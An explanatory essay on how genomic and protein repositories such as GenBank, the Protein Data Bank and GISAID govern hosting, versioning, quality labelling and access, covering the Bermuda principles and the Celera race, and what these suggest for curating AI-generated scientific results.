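# What the governance of open genomic data teaches about looking after AI-generated scientific results

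## What are scientific repositories, and what do AI systems now add to them?

A scientific repository is an organisation, together with its database, that accepts scientific records, stores them and makes them available to others. Biology has relied on repositories since the 1970s. A laboratory reads the sequence of a gene or works out the shape of a protein, deposits the result and receives a permanent number for it. Researchers elsewhere can use that number to find the record years later and build on it. Most journals require authors to deposit any new DNA sequence before publication, according to *How to submit data to GenBank*, a guide from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

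AI systems now produce predicted protein structures, designs for new biological molecules and mathematical proofs, all of which need the same care. These results arrive in bulk, often from private companies whose main business is something else. A set of such results offered for scientific use is an AI-generated scientific resource. It raises questions that biologists have faced for fifty years about where records are kept, what happens when they change, how far to trust them and who may see them.

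### Sequences, genomes and structures

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. A DNA sequence is the order of those letters along a stretch of the molecule, and a genome is all of an organism's DNA, about three billion letters in a human. Sequencing machines read DNA in fragments. Software then joins the fragments into an assembly, a set of sequences that together represent the genome, so even a plain genome record contains some inference. Many genes carry the instructions for proteins, which are chains of smaller units called amino acids. Each chain folds up, and a protein structure is a list of the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. Biologists want structures because a protein's shape largely determines what it can attach to and what it does in the cell. Finding a structure by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal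 of the protein, can take months or years.

### GenBank, the Protein Data Bank and UniProt

NCBI runs GenBank, the American collection of publicly available DNA sequences. Its October 2026 release held more than 60 trillion bases (NCBI, *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System*, 2026). GenBank exchanges data daily with the European Nucleotide Archive near Cambridge and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ), so a scientist who deposits data in one reaches the users of all three (NCBI, *GenBank Overview*). The partnership ran on an informal agreement until 2023, when the three founders signed a written one (Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues, *The INSDC specifications*, 2026). The European archive alone draws about 500,000 web visitors a month (Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues, *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025*, 2025).

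The Protein Data Bank holds structures that scientists have determined by experiment. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now has more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026). American, European and Japanese centres maintain it jointly through one deposit system, as *Protein Data Bank Japan* describes.

UniProt gathers protein sequences along with what biologists know about each protein's function. Expert staff review the entries in one section, Swiss-Prot, which had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Software annotates the entries in a far larger section, TrEMBL. UniProt also has UniParc, a store of protein sequences that includes many the main database no longer shows.

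### How a record gets in

NCBI's *NLM GenBank and SRA Data Processing* describes how GenBank handles a submission. The submitter, usually a researcher or a sequencing centre, formats the sequence and attaches metadata such as the organism and the place and date of sampling. The submitter is also responsible for having the authority to share the data, and may choose a release date, typically to match a journal article. NCBI keeps the record private while software and staff check it, and assigns it an accession number, usually within two working days. Researchers can therefore cite the number in their paper before the record is public. If the quality is too poor, NCBI stops processing the submission, tells the submitter why and does not release the data.

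Otherwise the record becomes public when processing ends or on the chosen date. If the accession number or the sequence appears in print or online before then, NCBI releases the record early, which stops authors from publishing a claim while withholding the evidence. NCBI then indexes the record for text search, offers it for bulk download and adds it to BLAST, a tool that finds sequences similar to one the user supplies. BLAST is important because a user with an unfamiliar sequence has no accession number to search for.

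The information a repository requires at deposit limits what later users can learn. In May 2023, DDBJ made the place and date of sampling compulsory. *DDBJ update in 2025* (Ara, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that the share of its sample records naming a country rose from 71.2% in the year before the change to 90.9% in the year after.

Checking also takes people. At the Protein Data Bank, expert staff called biocurators review every structure before release. In 2025, about 20 of them worldwide had more than 20,000 deposits to review, roughly a thousand each. The American centre, which handles over 40% of deposits, received about 19,000 messages from depositors that year. Chithari and colleagues built a chatbot to take over part of this correspondence, noting that federal funding has not kept pace with inflation.

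NCBI can limit access to a public record in two ways. It suppresses a record when, for example, the submitter discovers contamination from another organism. Searches no longer find the record, but anyone with the accession number can still open it, so readers can still check the evidence behind papers that cite it. NCBI withdraws a record when public availability could do harm, for instance because the people sequenced never gave proper consent, after which nobody can open it, even with the accession number.

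### Archives and curated databases

An archive keeps what depositors send, while the staff of a curated database revise entries, merge them and discard some. NCBI runs one of each. GenBank is the archive. NCBI's *RefSeq Help* (2011) states that a GenBank record belongs to its submitter and that no third party can alter it. As a result, GenBank holds many overlapping records of the same well-studied genes. RefSeq is the curated database, a set of reference sequences that NCBI derives from GenBank, owns, and updates as knowledge changes. A RefSeq entry may combine submissions from several laboratories, and it lists the accession numbers of those it used.

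Archives and curated databases differ in who may change a record after release, but users can infer little from this about how carefully the record was checked beforehand. Staff at the Protein Data Bank, an archive, examine each deposit closely, while many entries in RefSeq, a curated database, come straight from software that predicts genes in a genome, and a person may never have reviewed them. In RefSeq, accession numbers for predicted RNA copies of genes begin with XM and those for curated ones begin with NM. NCBI advises users to test the predicted records against other evidence. Public biological databases therefore held labelled machine predictions long before the current AI systems existed.

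Curation can make records harder to find, as recent cuts at UniProt show. During 2025 it moved about 125.9 million entries out of its main database, and in January 2026 another 58.8 million were awaiting removal while 141.1 million would stay, according to two outside researchers, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*. UniProt had reason to want less repetition and faster searches, because near-identical proteins from thousands of bacterial strains clutter results. But the cuts fell unevenly. Only 12.5% of the viral entries in the count would remain, and 22.6% of those from archaea, single-celled organisms that biologists often know only from DNA in soil or water. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder accept that no sequence has been lost, since UniParc still holds them all, but they object that people who search in the ordinary way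 will not come across the removed ones. A curated database can prune this freely because an archive keeps what it removes, and without UniParc the same decision would have destroyed records whose value nobody yet knows.

### What AI systems add

Predicted protein structures were the first AI-generated results to arrive in large numbers. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and was trained on public data. EMBL's *Economic impact report examines the value of open biodata infrastructure* describes how the European Bioinformatics Institute, which also hosts the European Nucleotide Archive, worked with the company to make more than 200 million of these predictions openly available through the AlphaFold Database. That is several hundred times the number of structures that experimenters have deposited in the Protein Data Bank in half a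 century. The Protein Data Bank's biocurators would need about ten thousand years to review them all at their 2025 pace, so the information users need to judge how far to trust a prediction has to come largely from software.

The Protein Data Bank requires experimental data, so purely computed models must be deposited elsewhere. One option is ModelArchive, which accepts only models made without experimental input. According to the paper *ModelArchive*, the archive's staff collect the coordinates and a description of how the depositor generated the model, then check the submission and store it under its own accession code. GenBank follows the same steps. But because a computed model comes with no measurements, users have to rely more on the description of the method than they would with an experimental record.

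AI systems also add designed biological sequences, which are proteins or stretches of DNA that a model proposes and nobody has found in nature, such as an enzyme that survives higher temperatures or an antibody that binds a chosen target. Repositories of natural sequences ask contributors where and when the sample was collected. A design has no sample, so a useful account of its provenance (the recorded origin of an entry) would name the model, its version, the instructions it received and any laboratory results. Until someone makes the molecule and tests it, the record documents a proposal. Some designs are also dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. For example, a model that can improve a medicine might also improve a toxin.

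A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from accepted assumptions. Readers can in principle check it from the page alone, without a laboratory, though a long proof may take specialists months. Formalization shortens that work. A person or machine writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one. Proofs are now also published in batches, and OpenAI has published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. Readers of a collection that large need to know which proofs a computer has checked, which ones specialists have read, and whether the version they are reading is the one that was checked.

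### Four jobs, and who does them

Looking after any of these results involves four jobs. Hosting means storing the records and taking responsibility for keeping them available. Versioning means keeping each version of a record identifiable and retrievable after the record changes. In the RefSeq accession NM_000014.6, the final digit marks the sixth version. NCBI asks authors to cite the version number because the accession number alone does not identify which sequence they used. Labelling quality means attaching a flag or score to show users how far they can rely on an entry, as RefSeq does when it marks a record as provisional, validated or reviewed. Controlling access means deciding who may see a record and on what terms.

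One organisation can do all four jobs, and GenBank comes close, but they can also be cleanly divided between organisations, as they were for human genomes in Japan. DDBJ's Japanese Genotype-phenotype Archive stored data from 501 studies and 964,235 samples in 2025, but DDBJ did not decide who could use them. Researchers applied to a committee at another body, the Database Center for Life Science, and obtained the data from DDBJ after approval. Ara and colleagues write that the body managing the applications should merge with DDBJ in 2026 to improve efficiency, so the split evidently made coordination harder.

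Separating these roles matters for AI results because the producer is often a company. A firm that makes a million protein designs could give the files to a public host, leave decisions about risky designs to an independent committee, and have specialists elsewhere label the designs for quality.

### Open, registered and controlled access

Open access means that anyone may read and download the data without asking or registering, as with GenBank. NCBI places no restrictions on the use or redistribution of GenBank data, though it warns that some submitters may claim patents or other rights in what they sent.

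Under registered access, users must identify themselves and accept terms, but no one reviews their project. Under controlled access, a committee or official must also approve each user and purpose before releasing the data. NCBI also runs a controlled repository, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which holds data from studies of human volunteers. Anyone can read a summary of a dbGaP study, but users must apply to see individual participants' records. The account service that DDBJ launched in March 2025 likewise separates checking who a user is (authentication) from deciding what that user may open (authorization).

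Datasets on the same subject can have different levels of access. Human genomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, an international survey of genetic variation, are open to all, while those in the Japanese archive are under controlled access. A repository can also refuse a kind of data. Since 16 June 2026, GenBank has not accepted personal genome data from private individuals, such as consumer ancestry test results.

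Refusing a record is more effective than removing it later. Anyone may copy an open record and post it elsewhere, so when NCBI withdraws one, copies can survive on sites that NCBI does not manage. A host can open controlled-access data later, but it may be unable to restrict data it has already made open.

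## Why did genomics release data within a day, and what did that achieve?

A scientist who deposits a sequence in GenBank may keep it private until the matching paper appears. The laboratories that sequenced the human genome in the 1990s agreed to a much stricter rule, which was to put new sequence online within about a day of producing it, before they had analysed it themselves. Biologists call it prepublication release when data is made public before its producers have published their own analysis. The practice began among biologists who studied a worm, and the Human Genome Project, an international effort that ran from 1990 to 2003 on public and charitable money, made it famous.

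### The worm laboratories

Most of biology had the opposite custom. The genome scientist David Haussler recalls in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that, before the project, a successful investigator "held onto their own data as long as they could". *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history based on interviews and archives, traces daily release to the researchers who worked on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm.

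By the late 1980s, about 100 laboratories were studying the worm, many of them led by people who had trained at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. The laboratories had divided the research by anatomical system. Their projects took years to reach a journal, so they exchanged results at workshops and through a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*, to avoid repeating one another's work. They did not automatically share results with strangers. Reardon, Ankeny and colleagues (2016) point out in *Bermuda 2.0* that such sharing took place inside carefully managed networks of trust and credit.

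In 1983 John Sulston, at the Cambridge laboratory, set out to map the worm's genome by putting overlapping DNA fragments in their order along the chromosomes. One central laboratory could best order the fragments, but only the scattered groups that knew particular genes could say which fragment contained which gene, so Sulston sent out the map before it was finished. The computer network was then so slow that he often posted copies on magnetic tape, a month or more apart. Robert Waterston's group in St. Louis joined the work. In 1989 the mappers taped a nearly finished version to a wall at a conference on Long Island, where James Watson, then head of the American genome programme, saw it. He decided that the human project should copy the worm biologists' methods, including how they shared data.

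Sulston and Waterston were slower to share sequence than maps. Through 1993 they released only finished sequence, because unfinished sequence had gaps and misread letters and they did not want colleagues to build on it. Then Phil Green's laboratory improved its software for joining fragments and scoring the reliability of each base. In late 1994 the two centres began posting unfinished sequence on their own sites as they produced it, since the public databases did not yet accept it. *The Bermuda Triangle* reports that Waterston later attributed the change mainly to the better software and to good experience with earlier sharing.

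### What the Bermuda Principles required

American funders then had a much looser rule. Since 1992 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy had given their genome grantees six months to release data, partly to let them check it and partly to let them gain some advantage from their work. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, brought the main sequencing centres and their funders to Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston proposed that everyone adopt their practice, and Sulston wrote the draft on a whiteboard.

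*Genomic data sharing*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, reprints the text of the Bermuda Principles. It has three working parts:

- All human genomic sequence from centres with funding for large-scale sequencing should be freely available and in the public domain, where nobody holds exclusive rights to it.
- Centres should release assemblies as soon as possible, and some would release those longer than 1 kilobase (1,000 bases) automatically every day.
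- Centres should submit finished, annotated sequence to the public databases immediately.

The threshold of 1,000 bases was the shortest length at which Sulston and Waterston thought an assembly was likely to be accurate. In 1997, a second Bermuda meeting raised the threshold to 2,000 bases and defined finished sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 bases. In 1998, the project extended the principles from human DNA to DNA from the mouse and the project's other research organisms.

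Release within 24 hours was a target. Sulston's whiteboard draft included the words "preferably daily", and an NIH official noted after the meeting that weekly release might be enough. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre, Sulston's institute and the largest sequencing centre in the world, was posting data weekly, while St. Louis was posting nightly. Two years after the meeting, Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome programme, described the rule more firmly, telling Congress that the international standards required release within 24 hours.

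Supporters wanted daily release for several reasons. If everyone could see what each centre had sequenced, two centres would be less likely to sequence the same stretch, and outsiders could check the quality. Daily release also stopped the big centres from mining the data before anyone else saw it. Companies were filing patent claims on gene fragments whose function nobody knew, and daily release obstructed these claims because a patent office will not grant exclusive rights to something already public.

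Opponents of daily release also had real arguments. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who favoured open data and had no wish to patent sequences, boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than a day to check that its machine was working and its technician was competent. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who ran a non-profit sequencing institute, wrote in *Science* that scientists should be cautious about releasing unreviewed results. Some delegates preferred a regular but slower schedule, and the mouse and human mapping projects had just shortened their release schedules from 90 days to 30. Sulston replied that the daily data was a "prerelease", which people could use or ignore. His centre labelled it as incomplete and possibly wrong, which answers much of the complaint if users read the label.

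Patents divided the delegates by country. An American inventor could still file for a patent up to a year after making a sequence public, but many other countries allowed no such grace period. In those countries, daily release endangered even patents on genes whose function a laboratory had worked out. Reardon and colleagues note that some European and Japanese participants saw drug development by industry as itself a public good that a 24-hour rule might hinder.

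### Why laboratories complied

Most people at the meeting had no authority to bind their governments. But the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together funded about 90% of the human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their sequencing grants. American law prevented the NIH from forbidding patents outright, so the agency announced that it would monitor whether grantees tried to patent large blocks of raw sequence.

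Germany's research ministry allowed laboratories to keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of drug and chemical companies a further three months of privileged access. In March 1997, Collins and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy wrote to the ministry that if this continued, Germany was not taking part in the Human Genome Project. The leading German sequencer, André Rosenthal, threatened to refuse a grant worth about $12 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998, the ministry had lifted the policy for its sequencing laboratories. Years later, it said it could not trace any patents to the companies' early access.

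Japan and France made less formal concessions. A Japanese agency collected finished sequence every three months and reviewed it before release, which could delay publication by up to six months. After a stern letter in 1998, the Japanese sequencers moved to rapid release under an unwritten understanding with the agency. The French national centre released its own human sequence daily but did not promise to do the same for collaborations with other laboratories. China joined the project in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

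The centres also rewarded laboratories for releasing data. From 1997, a laboratory could reserve at most about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before. A laboratory that withheld data therefore lost parts of the genome to its rivals, and everyone could see it happen. Elbert Branscomb, who directed the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, called the system "punishment by public humiliation".

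Even so, some centres were releasing data only quarterly in 1997, mostly because of technical problems. Cook-Deegan and McGuire (2017), in *Moving beyond Bermuda*, write that nobody could monitor compliance closely and that the funders never fully enforced the rule. In their account, the principles held because few laboratories were involved, in only five countries at first, and about 50 people in one room could represent them all. Those laboratories shared one goal and sent their data to databases that had exchanged records for over a decade. Dissenters also risked exclusion from the most prominent project in biology. The companies that now produce AI-generated results in bulk are few as well, but they largely pay for their own work, so a public funder has much less leverage over them.

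### The race with Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years and for much less money than the public project. The public project mapped fragments before sequencing them. Celera would skip the maps, break the whole genome into small pieces and use computers to reassemble them. It planned to sell access to its database and patent a limited number of genes. Venter said Celera would release data every three months. When the public project's leaders objected that this broke the Bermuda principles, he answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

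The announcement endangered the public project, and in June 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked whether the project was now redundant. Collins defended it largely on access, arguing that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that its shareholders might later decide against giving data away. The project survived. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, most of the work moved to five large centres, and the project moved its target for a finished genome from 2005 to 2003, with a rough draft before that.

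The two sides announced a tie at the White House in June 2000 and published their drafts in February 2001. Celera had an advantage because it could download the public project's sequence every day, and it used that sequence in its own assembly. The public project had no such access to Celera's sequence, and Celera never made the quarterly releases. Many scientists criticised *Science* for publishing Celera's paper while the data stayed on the company's own website under the company's own conditions.

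In hindsight, the contrast between the public project and Celera seems less stark than it did in the newspapers. *The Bermuda Triangle* records that laboratories in the public project also patented genes once they understood what the genes did. The Bermuda principles had never opposed such patents. But when President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair issued a statement in favour of rapid release in March 2000, many investors mistook it for an attack on all gene patents, and biotechnology shares fell steeply. The rivalry with Celera turned a working arrangement among sequencers into a symbol of public science, and Waterston doubts that the Bermuda agreement would have had the same impact without the company.

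### Did openness lead to more research?

Celera's draft also created something close to an experiment, because for a while some human genes were under the company's terms and others were free. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) used this to measure how restrictions affect later work. In 2001, Celera's draft contained 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The public project sequenced all of them by the end of 2003, so each gene spent up to two years under Celera's terms before entering the public domain.

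Celera shared its data on stricter terms than GenBank's. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website or order a free disc, after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish the results. Companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

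Williams first compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others whose sequence also became available in 2001.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease by 2009 | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

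These gaps exaggerate the effect. The public project had targeted some medically important genes first, so the ones left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had published on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. This reduced the shortfall in publications from about 40% of the average gene's total to about 15%, and the shortfall in diagnostic tests from 38% to about 23%.

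Two further comparisons avoid much of this problem. In one, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that a gene had about 0.11 more publications a year once it left Celera's control, against an average of 0.24 a year for all genes. In the other, she compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes became free later. Publication rates for the two groups soon converged, but the genes freed in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits and diseases at the end of the decade, though the difference was statistically clear only in some years. Williams puts the overall reduction in research and product development at 20 to 30%, roughly the middle of her separate estimates, which range from about 12% to 45% depending on the outcome and the method.

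Academics could use Celera's data for free, but Williams suggests that research suffered because the terms left them unsure of what they could do with it. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. A company with an idea for a test had to reveal it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera was developing tests of its own.

Williams notes that scientists may have moved from Celera's genes to others, in which case total research fell by less than the figures suggest. She also notes that the study doesn't show the world would have been better off without Celera, since its entry may have led to the whole genome being sequenced sooner. She concludes only that, given that Celera had entered, paying it a lump sum to make its data freely available might have been better than letting it charge for access.

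The study also does not test daily release, because Williams compared free sequence with restricted sequence rather than fast release with slow. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite it as evidence that the daily-sharing strategy was better for innovation, but a public project that released its data every month on open terms might have done just as well. The evidence that speed itself helped is mostly testimony. Thomas Caskey, a geneticist who attended the first Bermuda meeting, recalled that virtually every cell biologist he knew began the morning with the latest entries. Researchers also published new information on 30 disease genes before the draft genome came out. This evidence makes it plausible that early release helped, but it does not show whether releasing data within a day was better than releasing it within a few weeks.

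### Who gets the credit?

Scientists normally disclose their findings by publishing them and receive credit in return, as *Sharing publication-related data and materials* describes. Releasing data before publication upsets this exchange, because a sequencing centre may spend years producing a genome, only for a small group with good software to download it, analyse it in weeks and publish first. Junior scientists would lose the most, since their careers depend on analytical papers, and some heads of laboratories had raised this worry in the early 1990s.

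In 2000 the NIH's genome institute tried reserving the right to publish the first assembly and broad analysis of a genome for the data's producers, while letting anyone else publish on particular genes. The arguments continued, and in January 2003 the Wellcome Trust gathered about 40 producers, users, database staff and journal editors in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003) records what they agreed.

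They confined the strictest rules to what they called community resource projects, which set out mainly to create data or materials for other scientists to use. For these they assigned separate duties:

- Funders should make free and unrestricted release a condition of the grant, support central databases, and give producers enough money to curate their data and carry out a first analysis.
- Producers should release data of consistently high quality at once and without restriction. At the start they should also publish a description of the project, with its planned analyses and timetable, which users can cite before any results appear in print.
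- Users should cite that description, acknowledge the producers and respect their interest in publishing the main papers, while remaining free to use the data in any creative way.

The agreement also extended rapid release to the sequencing machines' raw output and to genomes assembled without maps, as Celera's had been. Scientists whose projects had other aims could choose whether to share early, and the participants asked only that the field develop incentives for them to do so.

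Users' duties conflict, because a user who may do anything with the data may also publish the producers' main result first. The participants admitted that they could not guarantee producers the first paper without restrictions that would defeat the purpose of early release, and they asked producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as a necessary risk. The report gives no count of producers who had already lost a first publication this way, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

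In May 2009 Genome Canada and other funders held another workshop, in Toronto. Participants included lawyers, ethicists and journal editors. The workshop's statement encouraged prepublication release for other kinds of large biological dataset, such as surveys of proteins. It also recommended early project descriptions, by then known as marker papers. Data producers could ask for an embargo, a protected period of ideally no more than a year in which to publish their first overall analysis.

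None of these remedies fully replaces what a producer gives up. A marker paper brings citations, but the Wellcome Trust report says it is not equivalent to a peer-reviewed analysis. An embargo protects the producers' main paper only if other scientists honour it, and an editor or reviewer has to notice when they do not. Money for a first analysis may be the most dependable remedy, because it lets producers compete with faster groups without slowing anyone down.

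### Structures wait for the paper

Structural biologists settled the same conflict by allowing scientists to delay release. They deposit the coordinates of a protein's atoms in the Protein Data Bank. In its early decades, the archive restricted some entries for up to four years after publication so that the scientists who had solved a structure could go on interpreting it. Today a depositor can ask the archive to hold a structure until the paper appears, for no more than a year after deposit. The NIH has required its grantees to share crystallographic coordinates since 1996, according to its *Data Sharing FAQs*, but it did not require daily release.

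The difference makes sense given how the work is organised. A single laboratory can solve a structure and write a complete paper about it, so it loses a lot by releasing the structure early, and the release helps few others finish their own work. A few thousand bases of human DNA were not enough for a paper, and other centres needed them to complete the genome. The Fort Lauderdale participants made much the same distinction, suggesting that large-scale programmes to determine protein structures develop their own release rules and leaving ordinary laboratories to choose.

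### Release after sequencing became cheap

Once sequencing became cheap, thousands of laboratories could produce large datasets, and a few funders no longer had leverage over all of them. Gitter (2011), a legal scholar, observed that open release was the norm for large, publicly funded genomic databases, but that many smaller projects producing vast amounts of data did not share it. *The Sequenced Angiosperm Genomes and Genome Databases*, a review of work on flowering plants, says that rapid sharing under the Toronto statement still needs improvement. It suggests that producers could limit access to registered academics, or let people search a genome without downloading it. Such measures might persuade reluctant producers to share something, but they abandon the unrestricted use called for at Fort Lauderdale. Projects on human volunteers also had to protect privacy, so they could not simply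 post everything.

Companies that test patients' genes now find many new variants, and they differ widely in what they share. In 2017 Cook-Deegan and McGuire listed several that contributed their findings to ClinVar, a free public database of human genetic variants. Myriad Genetics, known for its tests for inherited breast cancer risk, kept its results as trade secrets. A firm that uses public data without sharing its own gains an advantage over the others, as Celera did, but in medicine the missing data can also affect a patient's diagnosis. Cook-Deegan and McGuire expect the advantage to shrink as public databases catch up, until a private collection costs more to maintain than it is worth. Where no good public database exists, they expect private ones to multiply.

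## Who runs the public repositories, who pays, and what may users do with the data?

Daily release worked in the 1990s partly because databases already existed to store the sequences and give them to anyone. Biologists have built two arrangements for holding such records, paying for them and deciding what users owe the scientists who supplied them. In one, institutions in several countries hold the same open records. In the other, a single organisation, GISAID, shares influenza and coronavirus sequences only with registered users who accept terms that protect contributors.

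### Copies in several countries

GenBank, the European Nucleotide Archive and the DNA Data Bank of Japan form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC) and exchange records daily. The partner that receives a sequence checks it and assigns the accession number, and all three then distribute copies, as Ara and colleagues describe.

The INSDC partners' informal agreement became inadequate once they decided to admit new members, so they wrote down a common data model and minimum requirements for accepting data, as Kodama and colleagues describe. The founders could manage without these because they had long shared the same habits, but a newcomer's incomplete records would be copied into every partner's database. There is also demand for more capacity. According to *GenBase*, researchers in China rely heavily on the INSDC, and growing volumes of data slow down submission.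 China now has its own sequence database, also called GenBase.

The Protein Data Bank's partners made a formal agreement in 2003 and call themselves the worldwide Protein Data Bank. The American centre processes structures deposited from the Americas and Oceania, the European centre those from Europe and Africa, and the Japanese centre most of those from Asia. Every partner publishes the same files, but only the American centre can write to the master archive, so the copies stay identical.

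If one of these institutions closed, the others would still hold its public records under the same accession numbers, so citations in old papers would still lead to the data. But the closure would harm its staff and services, and the remaining partners would have to take on its depositors. If the American Protein Data Bank centre closed, another partner would also need authority to write to the master archive.

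This protection covers only open data. DDBJ's controlled archive of human genomes and its collections on gene activity and metabolism exchange only part of their metadata with the other partners, according to Ara and colleagues. Scientists elsewhere can find out that a study exists, but the exchange creates no backup copy of the data. A host that restricts a dataset therefore has to arrange its own backups.

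The INSDC's open terms let a company develop a vaccine from INSDC records or train an AI model on the whole collection without paying or registering, though patents may still restrict some uses. *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing* calls this ideal in many respects for outbreak data, but adds that it works for public health only if scientists are comfortable uploading their sequences. In the 2000s, many scientists and governments were uncomfortable uploading their influenza sequences on these terms.

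### Why influenza got its own database

The Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico set up an influenza database with money from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) around 1997, when H5N1, a strain of bird flu, killed people in Hong Kong. According to *Data, disease and diplomacy* (Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, 2017), a history based on more than 20 interviews, the database's managers put the H5 data behind a password after the virus began to spread internationally in 2004, because several affected countries did not want their sequences released without permission. Scientists without the password could not compare their own viruses with the protected data. In February 2006 the Italian veterinary scientist Ilaria Capua, who had received the first H5N1 sample from Africa, turned down an offer of access in return for her data. She put the sequence in GenBank, where everyone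 could see it.

Capua objected to secrecy. Indonesia considered it unfair that companies had used samples from Southeast Asia to develop vaccines that many of the affected countries could not afford. In December 2006 Indonesia, which then had more human H5N1 cases than any other country, stopped sharing its virus samples, leaving the World Health Organization (WHO) without a complete picture of how the virus was evolving.

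Peter Bogner, a studio executive who knew about licensing media content, had by then taken up the problem. In August 2006 he, Capua and two other scientists published a letter in *Nature*, signed by more than 70 scientists, proposing a new consortium whose members would share bird flu data with each other and then deposit it in the INSDC databases within six months. That plan would have protected contributors and kept copies in several countries. But Bogner and some of the influenza scientists came to believe that contributors would not accept archives that allowed anonymous downloads. The organisation they launched in May 2008, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data (GISAID), kept the data under its own terms. Bogner supplied most of the starting money, a seven-figure sum.

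GISAID uses registered access. Anyone may join after proving their identity once and accepting an agreement. Under its main terms, users must:

- credit the laboratories that supplied the data;
- make their best efforts to collaborate with those laboratories;
- pass the data only to other registered users;
- place no restrictions of their own on the data, though they may develop commercial products from it.

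Contributors keep whatever rights they had before. The table compares these terms with those of the INSDC.

| | INSDC | GISAID |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | Three public institutions, each with a copy | One organisation |
| Who may download them | Anyone, anonymously | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms |
| Passing data on | Allowed | Only to other registered users |
| Binding duties to contributors | None | Credit, and best efforts to collaborate |
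| Commercial products | Allowed | Allowed |

These main terms do not rule out training an AI model on GISAID data, but a developer could not publish the training set for outsiders to check. They also do not settle whether releasing a model that can reproduce sequences it was trained on would count as sharing the data.

GISAID's reliance on one host caused trouble almost immediately. Its first database was in Switzerland, where GISAID and its partners had a legal dispute over their contracts. The German government offered to act as host, and GISAID opened a new database in Germany in 2009. Because contributors still owned their data, GISAID could move it with their consent, which an INSDC partner would not have needed.

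### GISAID in the COVID-19 pandemic

GISAID had about 6,500 users in 2016. Scientists shared 8,376 influenza sequences from human samples through it in 2010 and 14,502 in 2020. By the end of June 2023, 216 countries and territories had shared more than 15.8 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences through it, according to *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments*. GenBank had about half as many, by the count in *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing*.

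GISAID (2026) calculates that the average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences only through GISAID. That average gives the Bahamas, with a few hundred sequences, the same weight as a country with millions, so the 90% does not apply to the collection as a whole. Judging by the totals, at least half of GISAID's sequences were missing from GenBank. Still, many smaller countries have shared their sequences with the world mainly through GISAID. Part of this preference is probably due to GISAID's protective terms, which address complaints that Indonesia and others had made. Part may also be habit, because influenza laboratories were already using GISAID when the pandemic began.

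GISAID also says it made the first SARS-CoV-2 genome public, on 10 January 2020. *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing* gives the same date, but *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* dates the first sharing with WHO to 11 January and the first public submission to GenBank to 12 January. Quartz found no online trace of the earlier submission before 12 January outside GISAID's own database. If another institution had held a dated copy of GISAID's records, as INSDC partners do of one another's, it could probably have settled the question quickly.

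### Disputes over cutting off users

In March 2023 the evolutionary biologist Florence Débarre and colleagues posted a report on the origin of the pandemic, using sequences they found in GISAID. A Chinese group had uploaded the data, which came from the Huanan market in Wuhan, and had not yet published its own paper. GISAID suspended access for all the report's authors and restored it a day later as a "show of goodwill", according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). In an email that month, GISAID (2023) argued that publishing an analysis before the data's producers did would scoop them and breach the duty to collaborate.

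The scientists at Fort Lauderdale had faced the same conflict in 2003 and asked producers to release data early and accept that users would occasionally breach etiquette. GISAID made the etiquette a condition of access. But the duty to make "best efforts" is vague, and GISAID asked the group that had produced the data whether the authors had met it. A producer who wants more time has an interest in the answer, and here the data bore on how the pandemic started.

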